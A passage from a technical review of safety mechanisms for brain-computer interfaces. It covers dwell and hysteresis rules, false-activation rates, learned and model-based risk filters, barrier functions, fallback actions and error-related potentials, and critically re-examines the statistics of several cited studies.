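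Many designers therefore put a detector for rest in front of the decoder that picks the command. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because a user can be mentally active, such as by imagining playing the piano, without meaning any of the available commands. The paper adds a second check that rejects activity unlike any command the decoder has learned.

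Waiting can't replace these detectors. The headset interface that Zhang and colleagues built acts only after three identical outputs in a row. If a decoder with two options gave random, independent outputs while the user rested, three identical outputs in a row would still occur after seven outputs on average, so the rule would only delay a false activation by a few windows. This system protects the user by starting to decode only after they have selected an object with their gaze.

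### Repeated readings, dwell and hysteresis

Under the most flexible rule, the device keeps decoding until one command is far enough ahead. Suppose a decoder with two options is right in 70% of readings and its errors are independent. If the device acts once one option leads by six readings, it picks the wrong one 0.6% of the time, but it needs about 15 readings on average.

Dwell is stricter because it requires several agreeing windows in a row, and one contrary window normally resets the count. The wheelchair in *Evaluation of Switch and Continuous Navigation Paradigms to Command a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair* used a less strict version. The user extended an invisible bar by imagining a movement of the right hand, and the chair accepted a command once the bar had stayed above a threshold for about a second. A short dip below the threshold did not erase the accumulated time, but a longer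 one did.

Hysteresis sets a higher threshold to start a movement than to continue it. Suppose a device starts at 80% confidence and stops below 50%. If confidence runs 82%, 74%, 81%, 66%, the device starts once and keeps going, whereas a single threshold at 80% would start and stop it twice. Gaus and colleagues combine hysteresis with a refractory period, a short time after each switch during which the gate cannot switch again.

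Both features also prolong mistakes. After a false activation, the device in this example keeps moving until confidence falls below 50%, and during the refractory period it keeps moving even if confidence drops clearly. Gaus and colleagues warn that unwanted force from an assistive device could throw the user off balance. Such devices and robotic arms both need a way to stop that bypasses these rules.

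### Why three windows are not three independent checks

Dwell looks very powerful on paper. If 5% of rest windows falsely resemble a command, the chance that three independent windows all do so is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

But the windows usually overlap. When a system takes a two-second window every quarter of a second, each window shares 1.75 seconds, or 87.5% of its data, with the one before. A muscle twitch lasting a tenth of a second appears in about eight windows in a row, so a single twitch can satisfy a three-window rule. Suppose one false positive is followed by another 80% of the time. The chance of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%, which is 256 times the chance for independent windows.

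Three windows with no shared data would take six seconds. Even those would not be fully independent, since drift and fatigue can last for minutes.

Overlapping windows can still help, because some errors come from signals near the decision boundary, whose classification flips from one window to the next. Kueper, Kartik and Kirchner (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles*, tested this on recordings of 14 healthy people who reached for a button whenever they chose. The windows lasted one second and started every 0.05 seconds, so consecutive windows shared 95% of their data. Requiring more positive windows in a row, up to three, significantly improved single decoders' results. Going from one window to three adds only a tenth of a second to the wait.

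The team also combined different decoders by multiplying their probabilities. Two decoders that process the same window differently may not make the same mistake, so combining them provides a second check without a longer wait. A pair of decoders with a two-window rule beat the best single decoder with a three-window rule. The combinations showed no significant advantage over the best single decoder on isolated windows, so testing only on those would have missed the benefit.

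### Starting and stopping a live exoskeleton

Mitra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, used a time rule with eight healthy people wearing a robotic frame that moved the right arm towards a target. They imagined moving the arm to start the frame and imagined halting the movement to stop it near the target. The software analysed the latest second of brain signals 16 times a second and smoothed the resulting probabilities. It issued a command once the probability had stayed above a threshold set for each person for a quarter of a second.

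One decoder distinguished "start" from rest, and another "stop" from continuing. Separate decoders avoid a weakness of hysteresis, which treats a fading start signal as a wish to stop. Across two sessions, the start command worked in 61.5% of trials, and the stop command worked in 64.5% of those in which the arm had started. Both commands worked in roughly 40% of trials. When the stop command failed, the arm kept moving into a foam target.

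Successful start commands took about one second. In about a third of trials, the decoder settled on "rest" even though the user was trying to start. A correction for drift probably caused some of these errors. It shifted each new signal based on the average of recent ones, on the assumption that these included both rest and imagined movement. In the live sessions, the recent signals came almost entirely from attempts to start, so the correction made those attempts look more like rest.

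Waiting longer does not remove this kind of error, because the error affects every window in the same way. When Mitra and colleagues replayed the recordings with a correction based on the pause before each trial, the start decoder's ability to separate the two states rose from 0.55 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They have not yet tried the correction with live users, and they leave a fuller count of false activations to future work.

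### The price in seconds

How long a device must wait depends on how noisy the input is and how many errors the user can tolerate. In *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*, Williamson, Quek and colleagues (2020) calculated this wait for devices that act like two unreliable buttons. For example, imagining the left hand might register correctly almost every time, while imagining the right hand often registers as "left".

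Their method lays out the options along a line with a divider. The user signals whether the desired option lies to the left or right of the divider. Each signal raises the probability of the options on that side, by an amount that depends on the signal's reliability. The divider then moves to the point with half the total probability on each side, and the process repeats until one option is probable enough. A wrong signal slows the process, but later signals can outweigh it.

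One simulated example is a wheelchair with four commands. The BCI takes 0.3 seconds per reading and misreads one of its two signals 1% of the time and the other 30%. The designers add a safety margin of five percentage points to each rate and allow at most 1% of commands to be wrong. Each command then takes about 15 readings, or 4.6 seconds. At half a metre per second, the chair would travel 2.3 metres in that time.

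In the second version of the example, the designers have misjudged the BCI, and the true error rates are 10% and 40%. The same system now needs 5.7 seconds per command and gets 8% of commands wrong. The safety margin was too small for a misjudgement of nine or ten points. In further simulations, Williamson and colleagues found that a system that overestimates the noise becomes gradually slower, while one that underestimates it quickly starts to make many errors. When errors came in bursts, the system reached a decision sooner but was wrong more often. These two effects almost cancelled out if the user could undo mistakes, but a wheelchair user can't undo a movement.

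The method worked in a test with live users, though they pressed keys rather than using brain signals. Nineteen people used two keys to pick a target from 4,096 possible positions while the software randomly reversed some of their key presses. With a quarter of the presses reversed, they selected about 90% of targets correctly. They needed around 100 presses per target, compared with 18 when the software reversed none. The system used the true reversal rates, which a BCI has to estimate.

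*Optimizing Real-Time MI-BCI Performance in Post-Stroke Patients* puts the longest acceptable delay for a BCI at one to two seconds, so 4.6 seconds per steering command is too slow. Williamson and colleagues also say that their method suits steering poorly. It works better when one choice determines a long stretch of movement, such as picking a room and letting the wheelchair drive there. A wait of five or ten seconds then occurs once per journey instead of at every turn.

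### NeuroCommitSSM: a score for readiness

The decoder from Sultan and colleagues, introduced in the first section, predicts the timing of a command separately. They recorded EEG, muscle activity and eye movements from 32 people who grasped a clock, picked up a dropped bottle, switched a fan on or off, moved a plant and waved. Every quarter of a second, a neural network processes the latest two-second window of these signals and produces the probability that the user is acting rather than resting, a guess at which of the five tasks the user is doing, and a readiness score between 0 and 1. The network learned the readiness score from the timing of each window relative to the start of an action.

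If the probability of action is too low, the software sets readiness to zero. Otherwise, readiness must stay above an upper threshold for a set number of windows before the system issues a "commit", its signal to start moving. The system returns to waiting when readiness falls below a lower threshold.

A program called the supervisor then decides whether the robot may move. It has three states. In HOLD, the robot waits. In ASSIST, it works towards a situation in which the movement is possible. It enters COMMIT and carries out the movement only if the user's readiness has lasted long enough and two feasibility checks have stayed positive for a set time:

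- The camera check requires a visible target, reliable depth measurements, a stable scene and no obstacle too close.
- The robot check requires joint positions that reach the target, a path without collisions and no joint beyond its limits.

Both checks continue during the movement, and the robot aborts if either fails. They can prevent a collision with the table, but they can't show that the user wants to move, so a false activation passes both if a cup is in view and within reach.

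### False activations and coverage

Sultan and colleagues tested the network on people whose data it had not seen in training. It misclassified 5.2% of rest windows as action, but with the time rule applied, there were only 0.75 false activations per 1,000 rest windows. At 14,400 windows per hour, that is about 11 false activations per hour of rest if the windows are consecutive. The rate in continuous use could differ because the test restarted the time rule at the beginning of every trial.

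*Induction of Neural Plasticity Using a Low-Cost Open Source Brain-Computer Interface* reports that similar EEG systems for rehabilitation made 0.5–2.8 false detections a minute, or 30–168 an hour. But those systems detected 67–85% of intended movements, while NeuroCommitSSM issued a commit in only about 30% of trials. The table also includes two of the other networks that Sultan and colleagues tested with the same kind of time rule.

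| System | False activations per 1,000 rest windows | Per hour of rest | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCommitSSM, all sensors | 0.75 | 11 | 30% |
| NeuroCommitSSM, no muscle sensors | 0.12 | 2 | 14% |
| NeuroCommitSSM, EEG only | 0.29 | 4 | 18% |
| Simple linear model, all sensors | 2.37 | 34 | 44% |
| Transformer network, all sensors | 6.49 | 93 | 85% |

NeuroCommitSSM has the fewest false activations partly because it acts less often. Removing sensors makes it look even safer, but coverage falls by up to half. Showing that its readiness score outperforms the rival networks would require adjusting all the thresholds until coverage was equal and then comparing false activations.

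Low coverage also lowers the share of the arm's movements that the user wanted. Suppose someone rests for most of an hour and tries to start 20 actions. At 30% coverage, about 6 start at the first attempt. With 11 false activations in the same hour, nearly two thirds of the commits would be unwanted. The feasibility checks would stop some of these, but only when the scene or the robot's position ruled out the movement.

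A well-timed commit can still start the wrong task. Across the five tasks, the network guessed correctly 66% of the time with all sensors and 35% with EEG alone, where chance is 20%. Sultan and colleagues argue that this does not affect the safety of starting, since the supervisor relies on readiness and feasibility instead of the task guess. That is true of the timing, but the arm may still reach for the plant when the user wants the fan on.

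The false activation rate may also be too low because of how the team labelled rest. It used software to mark periods of action and rest from EEG, muscle and eye activity, the same signals the network receives, and then refined the boundaries using the muscle signal. In daily life, people scratch, shift in their chairs and gesture without wanting anything from the robot. Labels based on muscle activity are likely to count these movements as action, so a commit during one of them would not be recorded as false.

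### The robot replay

The team then connected the system to a real robotic arm and replayed signals from two people whose data they had not used to develop the network. They ran 42 trials under each of four rules for starting a movement. In this test, a false activation was a movement that began while the recorded person was at rest.

| Rule for starting | False activations | Aborted | Success | Mean time as published |
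|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness only | 11.9% | 0% | 40.5% | 16.8 s |
| Camera check only | 100% | 54.8% | 42.9% | 19.4 s |
| Readiness and camera check, no ASSIST | 7.1% | 19.0% | 73.8% | 33.8 s |
| Full supervisor | 2.4% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 46.3 s |

The full supervisor raised successes from 17 with readiness alone to 41, a difference far too large to be chance. The fall in false activations, from five trials to one, is much less certain. Even if the one remaining case was also among the original five, an exact test for paired trials gives a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

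Successful trials took an average of 47.4 seconds with the full supervisor and 41.5 seconds with readiness alone. Some of this roughly six-second difference may come from harder trials that only the supervisor completed. These averages divide the total time by the number of successes. The published means make the supervisor look almost three times slower because Sultan and colleagues counted every failed trial as zero seconds, which lowers the mean more for a rule that fails more often.

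With the camera check alone (second row of the table), the arm started during rest in every trial, yet 18 trials counted as successes. The success rate therefore measures only whether the arm finished the task, even if it started before the user wanted it to.

### How 97.6% success fits with 30% coverage

The full supervisor can't start the arm without a commit, so 41 successes require a commit in at least 41 of the 42 trials. At 30% coverage, we would expect about 13. Coverage varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the two people whose signals the team replayed may have had unusually clear ones. But 41 of 42 is 97.6%, which is three and a half standard deviations above the mean, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

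Trial selection and extra time are more plausible explanations. The two people would have produced about 160 trials if they followed the standard protocol, and the paper does not explain how the team chose 42 of them. If the team chose trials that contained a commit, the selection itself would explain the near-complete coverage. The replay may also have given the system more time. A successful run lasted about 47 seconds, and if the signals kept playing while the supervisor waited, readiness had more chances to cross its threshold.

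In either case, the 97.6% measures how often the robot finishes a task once a commit arrives, not how often users get what they want. If the 30% coverage from the larger test applies, the arm would complete a task in about 29% of attempts (0.30 × 0.976), including any in which it does the wrong one. A user could try again after a failure, but a replay test can't show how many tries that would take or how tiring they would be.

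## Blocking commands predicted to cause harm

A mistaken command that gets past every gate and waiting rule may still do no damage. A movement that would spill a full cup is harmless over an empty table. A risk filter tells these cases apart by predicting what a command would do before the motors receive it.

### What a risk filter checks

The filter takes two inputs: the current situation s, such as the positions of the arm and the cup, and the command a that is about to reach the motors. From these it computes r(s, a), the predicted risk of harm, and applies a rule:

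if r(s, a) ≤ limit, carry out a; otherwise carry out the fallback action f(s)

Neither the user's intention nor the decoder's confidence appears in this rule, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Predicted harmless | Predicted harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The user intended the command | The device obeys | The filter overrules the user |
| The decoder got it wrong | The device makes a harmless mistake | The filter prevents harm |

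A risk filter therefore can't make a device go where the user wants. If a wheelchair is in an empty hall and the decoder keeps misreading "forward" as "left", even a perfect filter lets every turn through. But the filter predicts harm equally well whether the decoder is right 30% or 99% of the time.

In practice, a filter can't ignore the user's intention entirely. Tilting a full cup is harmful over the user's lap but correct over a sink. Touching the cup is a collision unless the user wants to pick it up. The filter for a robotic arm therefore has to assume something about the task, such as that the gripper may touch the cup but the forearm may not. If the assumption is wrong, the filter blocks a correct command.

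Filters of this type are common. Padfield and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found that 18 explicitly discussed shared control, mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and semi-autonomous navigation. GUARDIAN's logical checks and NeuroCommitSSM's feasibility checks are also filters of this type, since they depend on the robot and its surroundings.

### Phang and Hirata's copilot

*Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy between Human EEG and TD3* (Phang and Hirata, 2023) describes an early copilot with a risk filter that learns from experience. The task is a computer game on a 16-by-16 grid. Each command moves the player one cell left, right, up or down. When the player reaches a target, a new one appears at a random place. If the player crosses the edge of the grid, the game counts a failure and restarts from the centre.

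Two classifiers decode the same EEG recording of an imagined movement of the left hand, right hand, left foot or right foot. One uses functional connectivity, measured as the correlation between the signals from each pair of electrodes. The other uses band power, the strength of the signal at each electrode in five frequency ranges. Both apply linear discriminant analysis, which separates the commands with straight boundaries and gives each one a probability.

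The agent uses a reinforcement learning method called TD3. One neural network, the actor, proposes a move. Two more networks, the critics, estimate how much reward the move will eventually bring, and training uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate the reward. During training, the agent gained half a point for each step towards the target, lost half a point for each step away from it and lost ten points for leaving the grid. It received only four numbers, the coordinates of the player and of the target.

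The risk filter is another small network, which Phang and Hirata call the blocker. It takes the same four numbers and a proposed move, and predicts whether the move will end in failure. Training reduced the difference between its predictions and what happened in the game.

### One command through the decision tree

A decision tree combines the four components:

1. If the two EEG classifiers agree, their command becomes the provisional command.
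2. If they disagree and the agent's move matches one of them, the matching command becomes the provisional command.
3. If all three differ, the software averages the classifiers' probabilities and takes the most probable command.
4. If the blocker predicts that the provisional command is safe, the player carries it out. Otherwise the player makes the agent's move.

Suppose the player is in the rightmost column, the target is straight above and the user means "up". The EEG is noisy, and the classifiers give these probabilities:

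| | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity classifier | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Band-power classifier | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 10% | 40% | 25% | 25% |

The classifiers output "right" and "down", and the agent proposes "up". All three differ, so the software uses the average, which favours "right". Moving right would take the player off the grid, so the blocker stops that move, and the player moves up.

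Here the replacement happens to be what the user wanted. If the user had meant "down", perhaps to reach something the agent could not detect, the player would still have moved up, which is safe but not what the user intended. If both classifiers had output "left", the command would have passed uncorrected, because moving away from the edge is harmless.

The agent changes the result only when it chooses between classifiers that disagree or replaces a blocked command, so it has less influence than the word "copilot" suggests. When both classifiers favour the same command, their average favours it too, so steps 1 and 3 amount to plain averaging.

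### From 4.92 failures to none

Phang and Hirata tested the system by replaying EEG that another team had recorded from 12 healthy people. Each control scheme ran for 1,000 steps in each of two versions of the game. One version included extra targets that the agent could not detect but a human player could have seen. These targets stood for anything the agent had not been trained on or could not sense.

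The player left the grid 4.92 times on average with EEG alone and never with the full copilot. The blocker accounts for the difference, because EEG with a blocker and no help from the agent also had no failures, while the copilot without a blocker failed about as often as EEG alone. There were also no failures when the blocker checked only the averaged commands from step 3, so most of the fatal commands probably came from attempts on which the two classifiers disagreed.

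The agent's help had a smaller effect. With EEG and a blocker, the player reached an average of 44 ordinary targets in one version of the game and 53 in the other. With the full copilot, the averages were 51 and 62.

The blocker intervened 4.42 times per 1,000 steps, which left 99.56% of the steps to commands from the EEG. This intervention rate is close to the failure rate without the blocker, so the blocker probably gave few false alarms. But the 99.56% measures how often the player carried out a decoded command, including misclassified ones and those chosen with the agent's help, not how often the player did what the user wanted. A decoder with no information about the user's intention would still score about 94%, because a random move from a random cell leaves the grid only 6.25% of the time.

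Phang and Hirata also report that the copilot improves decoding accuracy by 5.16 percentage points even when the agent never agrees with the user. This can't be right, because without the agent's vote the tree gives the same commands as plain averaging, the method they compare it with. The apparent gain comes from their formula, which in some cases counts a command as correct if either classifier was right.

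### Scores that cannot be right

According to the preprint, the agent alone reached 1,068 ordinary targets in one version of the game and 1,002 in the other. Those counts are impossible in 1,000 steps of one cell each, since every new target appears somewhere else on the grid. Two random cells are about 10.7 steps apart on average, so a flawless agent would reach about 94 targets.

These counts also conflict with the paper's summary score. The score gives one point for an ordinary target and ten for a hidden one, subtracts penalties for failures and blocks, and then applies weights that can't lower the agent's total. The printed counts would therefore give more than 1,100 points, but the paper reports 92.67.

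The number of hidden targets reached is also uncertain, and it matters more. The agent never left the grid, and it reached more ordinary targets than any scheme with EEG, so the hidden targets are the only reason to involve a human in this game. According to the preprint's abstract, the copilot reached more of them than the agent alone, but the results section gives 6.08 for the copilot and 11 for the agent. The claim holds if 11 is a misprint for 1 or 1.1, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The abstract of the journal version, Phang and Hirata's *Shared autonomy between human electroencephalography and TD3 deep reinforcement learning*, omits the claim.

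None of this affects the comparison of EEG with and without a blocker, which remains the study's most useful result.

### When the decoder is close to chance

On a second public dataset, from nine people, the classifiers were right only 31.55% of the time (chance is 25%). The full copilot still never left the grid, but it reached only 20.44 ordinary targets. Most of the player's moves were wrong but harmless, and a risk filter does not correct such moves.

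Phang and Hirata responded by giving the agent more authority. It now controlled the player alone until human input arrived, for instance because a hidden target had appeared, and then the decision tree took over. The ordinary target count rose to 43.11, again without failures, while the share of actions from the user fell to 63.43%.

The user gained little from that remaining share. The player reached 1.22 hidden targets per 1,000 steps, compared with 6.08 on the first dataset, so most of the improvement came from letting the agent play. The design also assumes that the system can recognise when the user wants to step in. With real EEG, this requires telling rest from control, which the previous section showed to be hard. A better decoder might have helped more, since these appear to be the same recordings on which *BrainPilot* reached 62.0%.

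### Risk filters with live users

Razzaq, Brahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Control System for Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Using Self-Learning Neuro-Fuzzy Approach*, tested a risk filter with people who could see and respond to a simulated robot. The robot drove forward at a constant 12 cm per second. To turn it, the user looked at one of two checkerboards, one flickering 12 times a second and the other 13. Looking at a flickering checkerboard produces a matching rhythm in the EEG. As long as the robot was in a safe position, the decoded command set its direction. Otherwise, an obstacle controller took over the steering completely.

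The robot had an average of 6.65 collisions with direct control and none with the obstacle controller. The share of runs that reached the goal in time rose from 79% to 94%, and the average time fell from 92 to 85 seconds. The paper is mainly about a new motor controller, but an older one did almost as well and also had no collisions, so the obstacle rules most likely prevented them.

These users had unusually reliable decoders. The team kept only people whose decoders were more than 90% accurate, which excluded one of eight. With a weaker decoder, the filter would still have stopped collisions, but the robot would have spent much more time going the wrong way.

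The obstacle rules also show how a filter can overrule a good command. They classify the distances to the left, ahead and to the right as near or far. If only the way ahead is blocked, the robot always turns sharply right, even if the user signals "left", which would be equally safe.

Robot Trajectron V2's collision override gives similar evidence from monkeys with implants. In *Brain-controlled operator model-driven deep reinforcement learning for adaptive brain-machine collaborative control*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to share control with a simulated user who sends commands through an unreliable EEG decoder. In a robot target-search task, the agent did better than the comparison methods, especially when EEG accuracy was low. As with BRACE, the benefit for real users depends on whether the simulated errors resemble the errors those users encounter.

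### Filters built on a model of the device

Phang and Hirata's blocker had to learn from failures, which were harmless in a computer game. With a wheelchair, collecting a few hundred examples of driving down a staircase would be too dangerous. A learned filter is also not guaranteed to work in situations that differ from its training.

Because dangerous commands are rare, most of a blocker's interventions can be false alarms. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and a blocker stops 98% of those but also 5% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 commands, it stops about 10 dangerous ones and 50 safe ones, so about five in six interventions overrule a harmless command.

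A copilot can instead calculate the risk from a model of how the device moves. For the 16-by-16 grid, four rules are enough, each blocking moves off one edge. These rules need no training, prevent every failure and never block a safe move.

A *shield* extends this idea to devices that can't stop at once. Software works out the set of states from which the device can stay safe indefinitely, then allows a command only if every state that could follow is in that set. For example, if a wheelchair on a grid needs two cells to stop, the shield must make it brake before it reaches the last column. The calculation requires a model with a manageable number of states, so it suits grids and simple choices better than an arm with seven joints.

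For continuous movement, engineers often use a safe region instead of a list of states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, describes two ways to keep a device inside it. A switching filter leaves the command unchanged inside the region and hands control to a safety controller at the boundary. A control barrier function limits how fast the device may approach the boundary.

### The barrier formula

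Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin, so that the device is safe as long as h is zero or more. The filter then chooses the command u that minimises

|u − u_user|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

Here u_user is the command that arrives at the filter, dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the new command, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this linear form of the limit.

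Suppose the hand of a robotic arm is 10 cm from a shelf, the margin is 2 cm and γ is 0.5 per second. Then h is 8 cm, and the hand may approach the shelf at no more than 4 cm per second. If the decoded command is 10 cm per second towards the shelf and 3 cm per second along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the shelf to 4 cm per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged. When h falls to 2 cm, the limit is 1 cm per second. At the margin, the hand can move along the shelf or away from it, but not closer.

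The condition works because the maximum rate at which h can shrink is proportional to h. After t seconds, h is at least its starting value times e^(−γt). If the device starts in the safe region, this bound never drops below zero, so the device stays there.

The first half of the formula is called minimal intervention. On its own, it guarantees only that the device departs from the command no more than the limit requires, so a command already within the limit passes unchanged. In the situation where Razzaq and colleagues' robot always turned right, a barrier filter could have let the user turn left.

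| Filter | Response to a risky command | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Learned blocker | Stops it and uses a fallback action | None beyond its test results |
| Shield | Permits only actions that keep the device safe | No failure, if the model covers every possible outcome |
| Switching filter | Gives control to a safety controller | The device stays safe, if the switch comes early enough |
| Barrier filter | Makes the smallest sufficient change | The device stays safe, if the model and distances are right and a suitable command exists |

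*Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a filter for car racing that learns from experience how safe each action is, without a model of the car, and then applies a barrier condition to what it has learned. Compared with driving without help, the filter improved safety without reducing drivers' sense of control. Drivers also preferred it to a conventional filter that intervenes abruptly at the last moment. Because the barrier is learned, how well it protects drivers depends on its training.

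### A barrier filter for an assisted arm

A user's safe command and an agent's safe command can average out to a collision, as in the pillar example in the section on context, so a filter has to check the blended command. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier filter to the blended command for an arm with seven joints.

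After blending, the software must find joint angles that bring the hand to the target position and angle. The elbow can usually go in more than one place. The team's solver, BarrierIK, looks for joint angles that follow the target closely and smoothly while every part of the arm satisfies a barrier condition for each obstacle. If the target lies inside an obstacle, the hand stops short of it or goes around.

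The team compared BarrierIK with a solver that ignored obstacles and with one that penalized closeness to them. A solver may accept a penalty to follow the user's command more closely, but a barrier condition is meant to be absolute. In simulation, the arm followed a fixed path that passed through a narrow frame and cut slightly into its edges, and then worked among slowly moving obstacles.

| Average collisions per run | Obstacles ignored | Closeness as a cost | BarrierIK |
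|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow frame | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Moving obstacles | 13.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

BarrierIK did not eliminate collisions, but contacts were shorter and shallower than with the cost-based solver. The formula's guarantee applies to a device that adjusts its movement continuously, but this arm moved in small steps, the solver approximated the barrier condition at each step, and the software did not account for the obstacles' speed. The movements were also jerkier, which matters when an arm is carrying hot tea.

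Ten people then used hand controllers in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket. Assistance without a barrier led to more collisions than no assistance. Adding BarrierIK reduced collisions, but the fewest occurred when people used BarrierIK without the agent's guidance. Some participants liked assistance with BarrierIK best, and others preferred no help of any kind. The differences in their ratings were not statistically significant.

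No participant controlled the arm with brain signals. The barrier condition doesn't depend on where a command comes from, so it should limit a misread command just as well. The smoothness and the user's satisfaction are less likely to carry over to a brain decoder, since a decoder with flickering output would repeatedly push the arm against the limit.

*CoNav Chair* (2025) also tested shared control without brain signals. In the study, 21 people without impairments drove an assistive wheelchair through a tight indoor space under manual, autonomous and shared control. Shared control was the most usable of the three, judged by efficiency, safety and ease of use.

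### What a guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees depend on accurate measurements. If the camera's estimate of a shelf's position is off by 3 cm and the margin is 2 cm, the arm can hit the shelf while the calculated h is still positive. According to *Physical AI*, a filter needs not only the correct formula but also recent measurements with known error limits, corrective actions that the device can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation finds no solution.

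A wider margin protects against measurement errors, but it also closes off places the user wants to go. *Towards BCI-actuated smart wheelchair system* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a wheelchair 70 cm wide that had to pass through an 80 cm doorway. With a margin of 6 cm on each side, it could not have fit through.

A filter that acts on faulty measurements can itself cause harm. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system received wrong sensor data and repeatedly intervened against the pilots, with catastrophic results. A person who steers by EEG has a much weaker means of resisting than a pilot who can pull on the controls, so a filter for a BCI needs checks on its own sensors.

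A guarantee may also cover something other than the harm in question. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) examined mathematical certificates that limit how far an EEG decoder's scores can move when the input changes slightly. Input changes designed to mislead the decoder reduced its accuracy by 25.7%, yet the certificate remained valid for all nine people tested. The scores stayed within the limit but moved enough for a different command to score highest. Similarly, a wheelchair with a barrier filter can be guaranteed to hit nothing and still take the user to the wrong room.

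### Choosing the fallback action

When a filter blocks a command, the device usually halts. This works well for a robotic arm over a table, because the arm keeps its position, nothing falls and the user can try again.

Tang and colleagues' wheelchair also stops if a command would cause a collision, and the system resets to its starting menu. Three patients and four healthy people completed all their indoor runs without a collision or navigation error, so the study provides little evidence of how well the stop works in an emergency. A stop also delays the user, who must choose a control mode again before entering a new command. The patients needed about seven seconds to select a command by watching flashing images and more than three seconds to confirm it by clenching the jaw.

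Those seconds would matter when crossing a road. At the chair's top speed of 0.4 metres per second, crossing six metres takes 15 seconds. If the filter detects a pothole halfway across and stops the chair, the user sits in traffic for at least ten more seconds, and longer if the decoder misreads the next command. Steering around the pothole or continuing slowly to the kerb would be safer. Stopping can also be the wrong response for a robotic arm. If it is pressing against the user's arm, holding still keeps up the pressure, so it should back away.

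A designer can handle this by comparing the predicted risks of several fallback actions, such as halting, backing away and following the agent, and choosing the one with the lowest risk. The filter must then be able to predict the danger of standing still. Phang and Hirata's blocker learned only whether a move leads off the grid, so it would rate halting in the middle of a road as safe.

Following the agent keeps the device moving, but it is safe only if the agent can detect the hazard. Suppose a wheelchair has a wall on its right and a glass door on its left, which the user can see but the laser scanner misses. If the decoder outputs "right", the filter blocks the command and the agent turns left into the glass.

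Phang and Hirata's design has this weakness, because once the blocker has stopped a command, the player makes the agent's move without another check. A second check would add little, since the agent and the blocker receive the same four numbers and neither can detect a hazard that those numbers leave out. Phang and Hirata suggest that the copilot could protect against dangers that only one party can detect. But their experiment hid only targets, not hazards, and the edge of the grid was always in the same place.

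Real sensors can miss hazards. Tang and colleagues' laser scanners measured at a height of 35 cm, and to save computing time, the software discarded all camera points less than 10 cm above the floor. The system would have missed a low kerb or a step down.

The filter also needs a rule for giving control back. If it returns control as soon as the device is safe, while the decoder is still producing the same wrong command, the device lurches back and forth at the edge of the safe region. Kim and Parker Jones warn that an error can cause panic and disturb the brain signal, which makes the next command harder to decode. A gentle, early correction, like that of a barrier filter, is therefore likely to suit a BCI better than a sudden takeover.

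The user may be the filter's only source of information about hazards outside the sensors' view. *RGB-D Cameras and Brain–Computer Interfaces for Human Activity Recognition* describes a wheelchair project in which the user signals when the sensors have missed an obstacle. The navigation software then adds a virtual obstacle to its map and plans a path around it. *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* (Omer, Ferracuti and colleagues, 2025) explores ways to take that signal from the user's EEG. This adds a second noisy decoder, whose errors can leave a hazard off the map or block a clear path.

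## Letting the user veto a mistake

The user can catch misread commands that a risk filter misses because they are harmless. Someone who meant "left" and sees the arm go right usually notices at once. The system can prompt the user to confirm each command before the device moves, or let the user stop the movement with a separate signal, such as clenching the jaw or looking away. It can also monitor the EEG for the brain's response to the mistake, which requires no extra effort from the user.

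### What the error response looks like

An error-related potential is a brief change in EEG voltage after a person perceives a mistake, their own or a machine's. It is usually strongest along the middle of the scalp, towards the front. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes the classic form, which appears when people make a wrong choice. The voltage dips about 80 milliseconds after the error, and a larger positive wave follows at 200 to 500 milliseconds.

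The brain's response to a machine's error tends to come later. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, made a cursor veer off course and found a dip at about 250 milliseconds and a positive peak at about 400. Kumar, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, studied a robotic frame that moved or stopped the wearer's arm against their intention, and found a positive peak at 400 milliseconds and a dip at 600. A detector trained on one device may look for the response at the wrong moment on another.

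The response also depends on whether the person notices the error. When Liu and colleagues turned the cursor's path by 6 degrees, the positive peak averaged 1.5 microvolts if participants noticed and 0.4 if they didn't. In the group that reported what they saw, participants missed 21% of the 6-degree turns and 63% of the 3-degree turns. A veto based on this signal is therefore weakest for small, gradual deviations.

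### Reading a single response

Researchers see these waves clearly because they average many trials, but a device has to judge each movement individually. In the exoskeleton study, the positive peak averaged 3.4 microvolts after errors and 0.5 after correct movements. Kumar and colleagues discarded trials for excessive voltage only above 70 microvolts, so background activity can easily hide the response in a single trial.

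Wang, Chen and Lin (2022), in *Error-Related Potential-Based Shared Autonomy via Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, used a common method to classify single trials:

1. After each movement, the software takes the EEG between 150 and 600 milliseconds from 64 electrodes.
2. It averages the voltage over steps of 30 milliseconds. This gives 15 values per electrode, or 960 numbers in all, which form the list x.
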